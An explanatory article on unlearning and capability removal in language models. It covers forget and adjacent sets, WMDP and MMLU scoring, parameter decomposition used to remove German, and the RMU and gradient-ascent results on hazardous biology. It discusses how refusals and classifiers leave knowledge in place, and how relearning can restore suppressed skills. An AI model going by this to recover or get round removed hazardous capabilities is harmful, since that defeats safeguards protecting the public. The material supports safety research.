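# Removing one skill from a language model while keeping its closest neighbours

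## What it means to remove one skill and keep the ones beside it

Capability removal is the attempt to take one skill out of a language model while leaving its other skills as they were. Much of the interest in it comes from dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful ends. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen. A developer would like to release a model that helps the researcher but not the attacker, which is difficult because both rely on much of the same biology. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that has unlearned anthrax also loses knowledge of flu, vaccines and basic immunology.

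Languages are the other common test case. German, for example, is harmless to experiment on, easy to score, and has obvious neighbours. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a researcher at the company Goodfire destroyed a very small model's ability to predict German. Its ability to predict French and Spanish barely changed, but its Italian got worse, even though Italian is no closer to German than French is. The languages that are neighbours inside a model may therefore differ from those that are neighbours in the language family tree. However, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that languages do share a model's internal representations of ideas such as grammatical number, so changing one of them alters the model's verbs in several languages.

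### How a model stores what it has learned

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its **weights** are the numbers that determine how it calculates these probabilities. Researchers have run removal experiments on models with 8 million to 34 billion weights.

**Pretraining** is the long first stage of training, in which a program runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. The program bases these adjustments on **gradients**, which measure how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the model's error. **Fine-tuning** continues the same procedure after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen set of text. **Activations** are the intermediate numbers the model computes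 while processing an input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. Researchers call a recurring pattern of activations a **representation** when it stands for something, such as "this noun is plural".

Ordinary pretraining does not assign skills to particular weights. Every piece of text can change every weight, and a weight that helps with virology may also help with cookery. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a model's weights hold no record that can be found and deleted, as an administrator could do in a database. **Entanglement** is the degree to which two skills use the same representations or weights inside a model. Two skills may be heavily entangled in one model and less so in another.

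### Saying what should go and what should stay

Developers cannot point to a skill in the weights, so they use data to specify what to remove and what to keep. The **forget set** represents the skill they want to remove, and the **retain set** represents everything the model should keep. The **adjacent set** is the part of the retain set closest to the removed skill.

For example, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) divides English Wikipedia into three sets. The forget set contains all biology articles, about 3.7% of the training text. The adjacent set contains articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The third set contains the rest, which covers culture, geography, history and the remaining sciences. The paper uses "retain" only for this third set, but usage varies across the field.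 In the German case, the adjacent set is French, Spanish and Italian, while English and computer code are less closely related.

The adjacent set needs its own score because an average can easily hide harm to it. The usual check on whether a model has kept its abilities is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Suppose that removing hazardous biology from a model also lowers its virology accuracy by 30 percentage points but leaves its accuracy in every other subject unchanged. If every subject counts equally, the overall score drops by 30/57, or about half a percentage point, which most readers would take for noise.

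Rinberg and colleagues make the same complaint that evaluators usually draw the retain set from a generic benchmark such as MMLU, and so don't measure the effect on knowledge close to the target, where most of the damage occurs. In *RA$^2$*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a model after a common unlearning method and found a seemingly healthy 56.4% on MMLU. When they placed a question about hazardous subjects before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer, accuracy fell to 29.4%, not far above guessing. This is a somewhat different kind of nearness, since the hazardous material was in the same prompt rather than in a related subject, but the overall MMLU score still didn't reveal the problem.

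Looking up the virology score on its own is a poor remedy, because virology, the MMLU subject nearest to hazardous biology, is also among the least reliable parts of the test. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions from each subject by hand and found errors in 57% of those on virology, against an estimated 6.5% for the test as a whole. Many of the errors were wrong answers in the key. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the virology questions as written and 93% on those without errors.

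The standard test of whether a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, of which 1,273 concern biology. Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and the writers screened out sensitive material. A low score therefore suggests that the model also lacks the more dangerous knowledge beyond the questions. Because the questions are proxies, the knowledge that most biology unlearning experiments treat as "hazardous" is already a neighbour of the real target, and some of it has legitimate uses.

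### Facts, topics and skills

Studies that report "unlearning" or "capability removal" may remove a fact, a topic or a skill. A fact is a single statement, such as where an author was born. A topic, such as virology, is a body of facts and the text about them. A skill is the ability to perform a type of task, which is how *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability. Reading German is a skill. So is working out why a laboratory procedure failed, which a person may be unable to do despite knowing many facts about biology.

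According to Li and colleagues, most earlier unlearning work erased particular samples or facts rather than whole domains. Success at that may be weak evidence that a method can remove a skill that rests on thousands of facts and on general reasoning. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish removing data from controlling capabilities, and they expect unlearning to work much better for removing data. One reason, according to Bogen and colleagues, is that a developer can delete a document from the training data, but a pattern the model has inferred across many documents is not in any one of them, and there is no agreed way to translate "remove this concept" into a list of things to delete. Rinberg and colleagues openly avoid this problem by treating a concept as whatever set of facts a yes-or-no classifier picks out.

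Much of the biology evidence concerns topics, even when a paper's title refers to capabilities. An experimenter labels articles as biology, removes what the model learned from them, and measures how badly it then predicts other biology articles. WMDP is a little closer to what developers fear, but it also tests knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. The language experiments are a clearer example of a skill, since predicting German well requires vocabulary, grammar and idiom together.

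### Loss, chance and the trade-off curve

Two kinds of score recur throughout this literature. One is **loss**, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. Loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69 nats; at one in ten, the loss is 2.30. Even a rise of 0.1 nats in the average loss means that the geometric mean of the right tokens' probabilities has fallen by about a tenth, and a rise of 0.4 means a fall of about a third.

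**Chance** is the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over every token in its vocabulary. With *V* tokens, each gets a probability of 1/*V* and the loss is ln *V*. For a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, this is about 10.83 nats, the threshold for counting German as gone in the *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* experiment.

Chance-level loss is a stricter standard than ignorance of the subject, however. A model that had never seen a biology article would still predict one far better than chance, because most of the article is ordinary English. For biology, the sensible ceiling is the loss of a model trained without the biology data. Wybitul and colleagues stop their unlearning runs shortly after that point because they take any further rise to reflect general degradation of the model. Loss can even rise above chance when a model confidently predicts the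 wrong tokens, so a very high forget loss does not prove thorough forgetting. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) corrects its reported figures for one version of this problem, in which a model may inflate the loss just by giving the relevant words extremely low probabilities everywhere.

The other score is accuracy on a multiple-choice test. WMDP and MMLU both offer four options, so chance is 25%. Scores below chance matter here too. A model that scores 10% picks the right answers less often than random guessing would, so it must still contain some information about which answers are right.

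Every removal method has a setting, such as how long it runs or how strongly it changes the model. Raising the setting makes the model forget more and usually causes more damage. A **trade-off curve** plots forgetting against damage, with a point for each value of the setting. The table below shows two such curves using invented figures, with all rises in nats.

| Rise in forget loss | Rise in adjacent loss, method A | Rise in adjacent loss, method B |
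|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A fair comparison of two unlearning methods measures the damage each does at the same amount of forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues, for instance, make all their comparisons at a forget-loss rise of 0.4 nats. Suppose instead that one paper reports method A at a forget loss of 0.2, with damage of 0.05, and another reports method B at 0.8, with damage of 0.25. A reader would conclude that A is five times gentler, even though B does less damage in every row, because A was tested at a lower level of forgetting. One can also fix the damage and compare the forgetting. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) does so by blending a model's weights from before and after unlearning, in whatever proportion brings its performance on untargeted data to a common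 level.

Real curves can cross, so that one method is better at light forgetting and another at heavy forgetting. The axes also differ between papers. Shilov and colleagues put forget loss on the vertical axis and retain loss on the horizontal, so the best results are at the upper left. The German experiment puts the removed language on the horizontal axis and English on the vertical, so the best results are at the lower right. If the damage axis shows average loss over the whole retain set, it can hide harm to the closest neighbours, just as an MMLU score can. Shilov and colleagues draw one curve for general knowledge and a separate one for the subjects next to biology.

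### Removal and suppression

A model that fails every question about a subject may have lost the knowledge, or its weights may still hold the knowledge in a form that no longer reaches its answers. The second case is called **suppression**. The most common commercial safeguards are training models to refuse harmful requests and running classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. As Anthropic acknowledges, neither changes what the underlying model has stored. A determined attacker may get past both.

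**Unlearning** means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen skill. This alters the weights, but altered weights alone don't show that the knowledge or skill is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to describe how the last stage of a model can become insensitive to a concept, so that almost nothing about it appears in the output, while earlier layers still encode it. The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts unlearning methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. It treats suppression as the more practical aim because complete removal is hard to achieve without harming the model and even harder to guarantee.

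The opposite failure, which is less often discussed, is to remove the training data completely but little of the skill. Bogen and colleagues define removal as eliminating the influence of particular training data, and the accepted "gold standard" is to train a new model from scratch without that data. The new model has learned nothing from the deleted documents, but it may still arrive at much the same content by generalising from what remains. For example, a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman could still produce something that looks like one.

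To tell removal from suppression, researchers mostly use a **relearning test**, in which they retrain the model on the removed subject and measure how quickly the skill returns. Any model can learn a subject given enough material, so this speed must be compared with that of a model that never had the skill. If the unlearned model learns much faster, some of the skill had remained. The amount of retraining also matters. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents an attacker of limited means, and that with far more data or computing power, we should expect partial recovery even in models that never saw the subject.

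### Where to intervene, and three views of what is possible

Developers can remove a skill at three stages. Before training, they can leave documents or passages about the skill out of the pretraining data, which is called **data filtering**. During training, they can use **gradient routing**, in which text about the skill updates only certain weights that they can later delete. After training, they can modify the finished model to remove the skill, which is called **unlearning**.

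The options differ as much in cost as in principle. Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of skills, so a developer who wants to offer virology skills only to vetted laboratories must pay for two full pretraining runs. Gradient routing is meant to produce both versions from a single run, but the developer has to choose the skills in advance. Changing a finished model costs much less. It is also the only option for anyone who did not train the model, and Li and colleagues observe that most people who use a model have no say in what went into its pretraining.

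Researchers disagree about how finely any of this can work, and three views are in circulation.

- **Fine editing after training is possible.** *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* presents the German result as an early sign that people who can see a model's parts can change one and leave its neighbours alone. Li and colleagues are hopeful about unlearning too, by a blunter method and for hazardous knowledge.
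- **Separation has to be built in during training.** Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues hold that a skill is very hard to extract once it has spread through the weights, and that developers should confine it to removable weights from the start.
- **Some skills cannot be separated at all.** Barez and colleagues argue that a model can rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it has kept, so that a thorough removal would have to take the harmless knowledge as well.

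These positions are closer than they look. Roland and colleagues, who argue for building separation in, list entangled capabilities first among their method's limitations, and Anthropic concedes that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

The disagreement comes down to three questions that experiments can address. The first is how far the damage from careful editing spreads. Many developers could accept harm to a narrow band of closely related material, but not to ordinary medicine. The second is why neighbouring skills suffer. The cause may be how a particular model happened to store its skills, in which case a different training procedure would help. But it may be that the subjects themselves are inseparable, since nobody can understand vaccines without understanding viruses, and then no training procedure would help. The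 third is whether the removed skill comes back. If a short period of retraining restores it, the edit is of little use against a determined attacker, even if it spares every neighbouring skill.

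## Editing a trained model's parts: removing German and sparing French and Spanish

Most unlearning methods can change any of a model's weights. Training adjusts whichever ones raise the loss on the forget set without raising it on the retain set, so a skill missing from the retain set has no protection. The case for fine editing is that a developer who knew which weights handle German could change only those. French would then survive even if it were missing from the retain set, because it doesn't depend on those weights.

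For this to work, the model must contain at least one part that it needs for German but not for French, and there must be a way to find that part. Researchers who study the insides of models have mostly looked for structure in the activations. Goodfire, the company behind the German experiment, compares the weights to program code and argues that reading a model's activations does not explain the computations that produced them. Its researchers therefore look for parts in the weights, using a family of methods called parameter decomposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this work and decomposes a whole language model, though a very small one.

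### Splitting a weight matrix into pieces

A model's weights sit in tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix takes in a list of activations and turns it into another list. Parameter decomposition rewrites a matrix *W* as a sum of much simpler matrices:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ + Δ

Each product *uv*ᵀ is a **parameter subcomponent**, or "piece" for short. It is a rank-one matrix, so two lists of numbers define it completely. The first, *v*, is its read direction, the pattern of activations it responds to, and the second, *u*, is its write direction, the pattern it adds to the output. Given activations *x*, the piece computes the number *v*·*x*, which measures how strongly *v* is present in *x*, and adds that multiple of *u* to the output. The last term, Δ, holds whatever the pieces don't capture, and training keeps it small. A 768-by-768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers,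 while each piece of it is defined by only 1,536.

Suppose a developer multiplies one piece by a number *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. The matrix's output changes by (*s* − 1)(*v*·*x*)*u*, which is zero whenever *v*·*x* is zero, whatever the value of *s*. This is the main reason to hope that fine editing can work. If a piece responds strongly to German and hardly at all to anything else, rescaling it should change how the model handles German and little else.

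Any matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, most of them uninformative, so the method needs a way to favour sums whose pieces correspond to separate jobs inside the model. It must also allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, because a model can store more patterns than that by letting them overlap slightly.

### Testing which pieces a text needs

The training process repeatedly switches pieces of the model off. For every piece, at every token, a separate network estimates a **causal importance** *g* between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the model needs the piece there, and 0 means it can do without it. Training penalises high values, so that only a few pieces count as needed at each token. It also penalises pieces that matter very often, which encourages a piece doing two unrelated jobs to split in two.

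The method then gives each piece a **mask** *m*, the number by which it multiplies that piece:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, where *r* lies between 0 and 1

A fully needed piece keeps a mask of 1 whatever *r* is, while a completely unneeded piece can have any mask from 0 (off) to 1 (on). Training requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same for every choice of *r*.

Switching off all the unneeded pieces together and checking that the predictions stay intact is too easy a test to pass. Suppose one piece raises the score of a word by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unneeded, although removing either by itself would change the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the decomposition contains a separate piece for every text in the training data and only that piece is marked as needed for that text. It would reproduce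 the model's outputs perfectly, but it would be a giant lookup table with no connection to how the model works. A test that requires the predictions to stay intact when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed rules out both cases.

No program can try every combination. Choosing *r* at random covers the typical ones but rarely finds the worst. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the version used for German, adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging values of *r*, and trains the pieces to withstand them. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the pieces without this step, the search could find masks that made the reconstructed model's predictions worse than random.

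This matters for editing because a developer who rescales pieces is choosing masks. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing some of a model's knowledge of biology by masking the pieces that matter only in biology texts. Ideally, the model would behave as before on all other texts. If the decomposition had a systematic flaw, the edit could damage the model's behavior on many texts unrelated to biology.

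The decomposition is only partly robust to masking. The gap between the original and masked predictions, measured by KL divergence (which is zero when the two agree), was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore ruin the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should have to survive every such search, and their reason is fairly convincing. Idle pieces still contribute a little noise. If a thousand of them each add or subtract 0.01 at random, the total usually stays well below 1. An optimiser that removes only the negative ones, about five hundred of them, leaves a total of about 5, even though no single piece was important. They suggest testing whether the decomposition holds up under the edits people would actually make. That standard is easier to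 meet when an edit touches one piece than when it touches hundreds, as an edit for biology might.

### From toy models to a small language model

The method went through two earlier versions in about a year and a half. The first, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, appeared in January 2025. Each of its components could span the entire network, so storing one took as much memory as the whole model. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered for a given input. On three toy networks whose correct decomposition was known, it mostly found the right components, but it needed a lot of tuning and mixed some of them together.

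*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* followed in June 2025 and introduced the rank-one pieces, the network that predicts their importance, and the random masks. In one test that Goodfire describes, a toy network stored five features in only two dimensions, and the method recovered each feature as a separate piece. The 2026 version added the adversarial search and the penalty on pieces that matter too often, which let the method decompose a model trained on ordinary text.

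That model has four layers and 67 million weights, and was trained on part of the Pile, a large, mostly English text collection. Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 of its matrices into pieces, allowing up to 38,912. About 10,000 were used, and the model needs about 205 of them for a typical token. With every piece switched on and Δ left out, its loss is 2.72 nats, against 2.71 for the original. With random masks, the loss is 2.84 nats, which the original model reached after 27% of its training. The pieces therefore account for much of what the model does, but it loses some ability when the unneeded ones vary.

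There is also some evidence that the pieces reflect real structure. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed. Two methods that decompose activations used more parts as more became available, splitting broad patterns into narrower ones.

In an early attempt at editing, which had mixed results, Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that matters at the start of emoticons. They changed its write direction so that the model would predict an "o" next, which would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. They compared this edit with LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes LoRA as the leading way to fine-tune a large model by training a small number of weights. LoRA keeps the original matrix fixed and adds a low-rank matrix to it. A rank-1 LoRA adds a single *uv*ᵀ, the same form as one piece,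 but training chooses both directions from scratch.

At the same level of success on the task, the LoRAs trained on only ten examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both kinds of text less than the hand edit did. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it. In this case, knowing which part to edit gave no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning once there was enough data and a clear instruction about what to preserve.

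### Removing German with one number

The German experiment addressed the same question using the same model and decomposition. Lucius Bushnaq, first author on the decomposition paper, published it on 25 June 2026 as an exploratory study for a company hackathon. AI agents ran the experiments. German was the target because it seemed to be the model's strongest language after English.

Bushnaq's edit cannot add anything new to the model, because it keeps the read and write directions of every piece fixed and trains only the masks of a few chosen pieces, starting from 1. The training objective rewarded a higher loss on German, up to chance level, and penalised any drift from the original model's predictions on English. The German and English text came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that contains the same speeches in several languages. Training used between 2 and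 2,048 tokens of German and unlimited English. Each setting was run nine times, each time with a different stretch of German text, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each method and each amount of German.

A ranking selected the sixteen pieces that seemed most relevant to German. With very little German text, rescaling them reduced performance on German to chance and damaged English less than rank-1 LoRAs in all 24 matrices did. With more German text, the LoRAs caught up and eventually did better. But in the runs with 2,048 German tokens, both methods usually damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian too, and often destroyed them.

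The labels on the pieces suggested why. An automated labeller had written each label from examples of text where the piece matters. Thirteen of the sixteen labels referred to foreign or non-English text in general. One mentioned German along with Swedish and Finnish, and one mentioned only German. The piece with the German-only label is in the final attention layer's value matrix, which determines what information the layer carries over from earlier tokens. Bushnaq dropped the other fifteen pieces and trained a single number, the multiplier on this piece.

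In the better runs, this number went below zero, so on German text the piece wrote the opposite of what it used to write. About 4 German tokens, or roughly two or three words, were enough to bring German to chance with less than 0.10 nats of damage to English. Both the rank-1 and the rank-4 LoRAs needed 32 tokens. Some runs instead greatly amplified the piece, which also broke German but harmed English more.

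The effects on other languages differed much more than the token counts. The table compares the edits after training on 2,048 German tokens.

| Edit | Numbers trained | French and Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One German piece, sign flipped | 1 | Almost untouched | Damaged |
| Sixteen pieces | 16 | Often destroyed | Often destroyed |
| Rank-1 LoRA in all 24 matrices | About 55,000 | Often destroyed | Often destroyed |
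| Rank-4 LoRA in all 24 matrices | About 221,000 | Damaged, but less than with rank 1 | Damaged, but less than with rank 1 |
| Rank-1 LoRA in the German piece's matrix | 1,536 | Heavily damaged | Heavily damaged |

French apparently survived because of the choice of which piece to edit, and two rows of the table help to rule out simpler explanations. Confining the edit to a single matrix was not enough to spare French, since a LoRA confined to that same matrix still did heavy damage. Having very few numbers to adjust was not enough either, since the edit with only sixteen often wrecked French as well.

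The model's ability to handle computer code survived the single-number edit, the sixteen-piece edit and the rank-1 LoRAs, although the training data contained no code. This makes some sense for the two edits, because the model may not represent code as a foreign language. Bushnaq had no firm explanation for the LoRAs, but guessed that preserving the predictions on English also protected the parts of the model that handle code.

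### Why the English-only objective was informative

Bushnaq meant to preserve everything except German, but the instruction to the AI agent mentioned only English, so the agent assembled a retain set of English text. Bushnaq noticed the mistake much later. The mistake was useful because the single-number edit spared French and Spanish even though nothing in the objective rewarded this. If the retain set had included the two languages, their survival would have shown only that training can preserve languages in the retain set.

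A developer removing hazardous biology is in a similar position, because they cannot list every neighbouring subject in advance. Even a listed skill may be only partly protected. The LoRAs were trained to preserve the model's English on parliamentary speeches, and they did, but in some runs they heavily damaged its performance on the broader English of the Pile.

Other methods that work directly on the weights still depend on a list of what to keep. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that compares a network's activations on target data with those on reference data, and uses the difference to calculate which part of each weight matrix to subtract. The formula removed one class from a ten-class image classifier and left accuracy on the others stable, but the reference data covered those nine classes. The formula protects whatever the developer includes in the reference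 data, whereas the German edit spared French and Spanish without reference data for either.

The comparison with the LoRAs is still not entirely even. After seeing the damage to other languages, Bushnaq went back to the labels and chose a narrower edit, rejecting thirteen pieces with "foreign languages" in their labels. This in effect supplied the missing instruction. The LoRAs were not revised in the same way, and nobody ran one with French, Spanish and Italian in its retain set. Given the emoticon result, a LoRA with that instruction and enough data might well have matched or beaten the single-number edit. The advantage of labelled pieces is that a person can read the labels and notice this kind of omission before releasing the model, whereas a LoRA has nothing comparable to read.

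### How far the German result goes

The damage to Italian shows the weakness of relying on labels. Bushnaq asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to investigate. It confirmed that the piece was not purely German, and a quick look at the examples seemed to support this. Bushnaq and colleagues also found two pieces that respond mainly to a token's position near the start of a text, which the labels had missed. Someone who chooses pieces by their labels may therefore damage a skill that no label mentions, and would have to test for that damage separately.

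The training demand covers only masks between 0 and 1, and the successful edit used a negative mask, so meeting the demand did not guarantee anything about the edit's side effects. It is encouraging that French and Spanish survived, but this was an experimental finding that the method did not guarantee. The negative value also means that the edit did not simply delete a German part. Training lowered the mask from 1 to below 0, and it probably would not have gone past 0 if switching the piece off had been enough to bring German to chance.

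The figure of 4 tokens leaves out the great deal of German already used in the decomposition and the labelling, as Bushnaq also notes. By the settings that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's original training. If only one in a thousand were German, that would be 13 million German tokens. By the same settings, the network that estimates causal importance has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it describes. A developer would do this work once and could then make many edits, but for a single edit, training a LoRA on 32 tokens takes far less data and compute.

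In the comments, a reader asked whether the result was surprising, or whether a sparse autoencoder would have done the same. A sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool, learns a dictionary of patterns in a model's activations, and it would also have been trained on plenty of German and come with labels. The reader expected parameter decomposition to win but wanted to know by how much. Bushnaq replied that a fair test would be hard to design, because an autoencoder's patterns describe activations and do not directly specify a change to the weights. One could train a LoRA with one of its two directions fixed to such a pattern, but learning the other direction would mean training far more numbers. One could also add a constant anti-German pattern to the activations, but this would slightly disturb the model on every text, German or not. Bushnaq added that the decomposition code is public but the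 fine-tuning code is not.

The comparison remains open, and it may be less difficult than the reply suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, switching off a single French pattern in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model producing French but left its understanding of French intact. This matters for the German result too, because Bushnaq measured only how well the model predicts German text, and a model that can't continue a German sentence can still understand one. Bushnaq's model has 67 million weights and is barely coherent in any language, so its understanding would be hard to test.

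The most obvious limit is the size of the model. The May 2026 announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the German edit used the same tiny model as the paper. The choice of languages is also a limit. French, Spanish and Italian are all Romance languages, and the only Germanic relative in the test was English, which the objective protected. Dutch would have been a harder test. Swedish would have been too, because one of the sixteen pieces responded to German, Swedish and Finnish together.

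Bushnaq ran no relearning test either, but German would probably return easily, because the edit left in place the thirteen pieces for foreign text in general and the German piece's own read and write directions. The chance-level loss also suggests suppression, since a model that had never seen German would do better than chance. The edit changed one number, and setting it back to 1 would fully restore the model's German.

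## Fine-tuning a trained model to forget hazardous biology

Bushnaq's edit relied on a piece of the model that mattered mostly for German. Hazardous biology is harder to remove because it shares most of its vocabulary and ideas with ordinary biology. The models in this section are also roughly 15 to 500 times larger than the one Bushnaq edited. Developers have mostly fine-tuned these models with a training objective that rewards forgetting. Early methods made little attempt to choose which parts of the model to change. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to confine the change to directions that the model rarely uses for ordinary text.

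### Gradient ascent with a retain term

Ordinary training moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss, which lowers the loss. **Gradient ascent** takes the opposite step on the forget set. If *F* is the loss on the forget set and η is the size of the step, the update is:

*W* ← *W* + η∇*F*

Training a model only to maximise *F*, its loss on hazardous biology articles, soon ruins it. The loss has no upper limit, and anything that damages the model's English also raises it. Developers therefore minimise −*F* + α*R*, where *R* is the loss on the retain set and α sets its weight. This method is usually called Gradient Difference.

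Gradient ascent on the forget loss *F* also affects neighbouring subjects. If *A* is the loss on the adjacent set, a small step of size η changes *A* by about η(∇*A*·∇*F*). The dot product is large when the same weight changes would hurt both subjects. The retain term can offset this damage, but only for subjects that the retain set represents. The newer methods below try to shrink the dot product.

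The simple approach has performed badly in practice. Li and colleagues applied LLMU, a method built on gradient ascent, to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while its overall MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 45.2%. Its score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score.

### RMU and the loss of virology

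Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations at one layer instead of its predictions. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write out its two-part loss, which in simpler notation is:

forget part = sum of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² over the tokens of the forget set

retain part = sum of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² over the tokens of the retain set

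total = forget part + α × retain part

Here *h* denotes the activations of the model being trained, and *h*₀ those of the original model on the same text. The vector *u* is a random direction, chosen once at the start, and *c* sets its length. On biology text, training pushes the activations towards *cu*, the same meaningless pattern whatever the text is about, so the later layers receive little usable information. On other text, it holds the activations where they were. The forget part of the loss reaches zero when the activations arrive at *cu*, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no natural end point.

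Li and colleagues introduced this approach with WMDP. The March 2024 version of their paper tested a forerunner named CUT, which chose its direction less arbitrarily. CUT took the model's activations on a prompt such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism", subtracted those on the matching "expert" prompt, and pushed the model along the difference. For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, not the questions themselves, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. The team removed biology and cybersecurity from the same model, with these results (all figures are percentages, and chance is 25%):

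| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

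Accuracy on hazardous biology fell nearly to chance, while Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy dropped by only 1.5 points. Accuracy on college biology barely changed, but virology fell to chance in both models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removed introductory virology knowledge it should have kept. Gema and colleagues showed that many of the virology questions are faulty, but the faults were the same before and after fine-tuning, so they can't explain a drop of almost 30 points.

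The larger model's scores fell more. Yi-34B lost 6 points in college biology, 15 in college computer science and 38 in computer security. Its scores were higher to begin with, so they had further to fall, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this to the retain set, which was Wikipedia text and didn't indicate which biology to keep. They had also assembled a retain set of general biology papers, but the method worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because training on similar papers tended to restore what the model had just forgotten. This problem is more awkward than Bushnaq's English-only objective, which was an oversight. Li and colleagues knew which neighbours they wanted to protect, but protecting them interfered with the forgetting.

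The forgetting also reached knowledge outside the forget set. The team had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and both models were about as accurate on these as on WMDP, before and after the edit. Developers want forgetting to spread to more dangerous knowledge like this, but it evidently spread to textbook virology as well.

A further experiment removed school and college subjects from Zephyr-7B, and the damage to related subjects depended heavily on which subject was removed. Removing law lowered accuracy on law questions from 56.7% to 22.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics hardly affected mathematics, which went from 34.6% to 33.5%, though the model's mathematics score was already fairly close to chance.

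RMU's results have also been hard to reproduce on other models. Atil and colleagues scored it by multiplying how much a model had forgotten on WMDP by how much of its MMLU accuracy it had kept, each corrected for guessing. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but changed the scores of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3 by at most 0.01. Zephyr-7B, one of RMU's best-known successes, is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, the only model family in this comparison on which RMU worked.

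Poor tuning may be part of the reason, since Atil and colleagues found that the best α varied widely between models. Their version learns α during training and compares the directions of activations but not their lengths. It scored higher than RMU on three of the four models but got 0.00 on Llama 3.1, which by their formula means MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance. They measured retention only by MMLU as a whole, so the scores don't show what happened to virology on any model.

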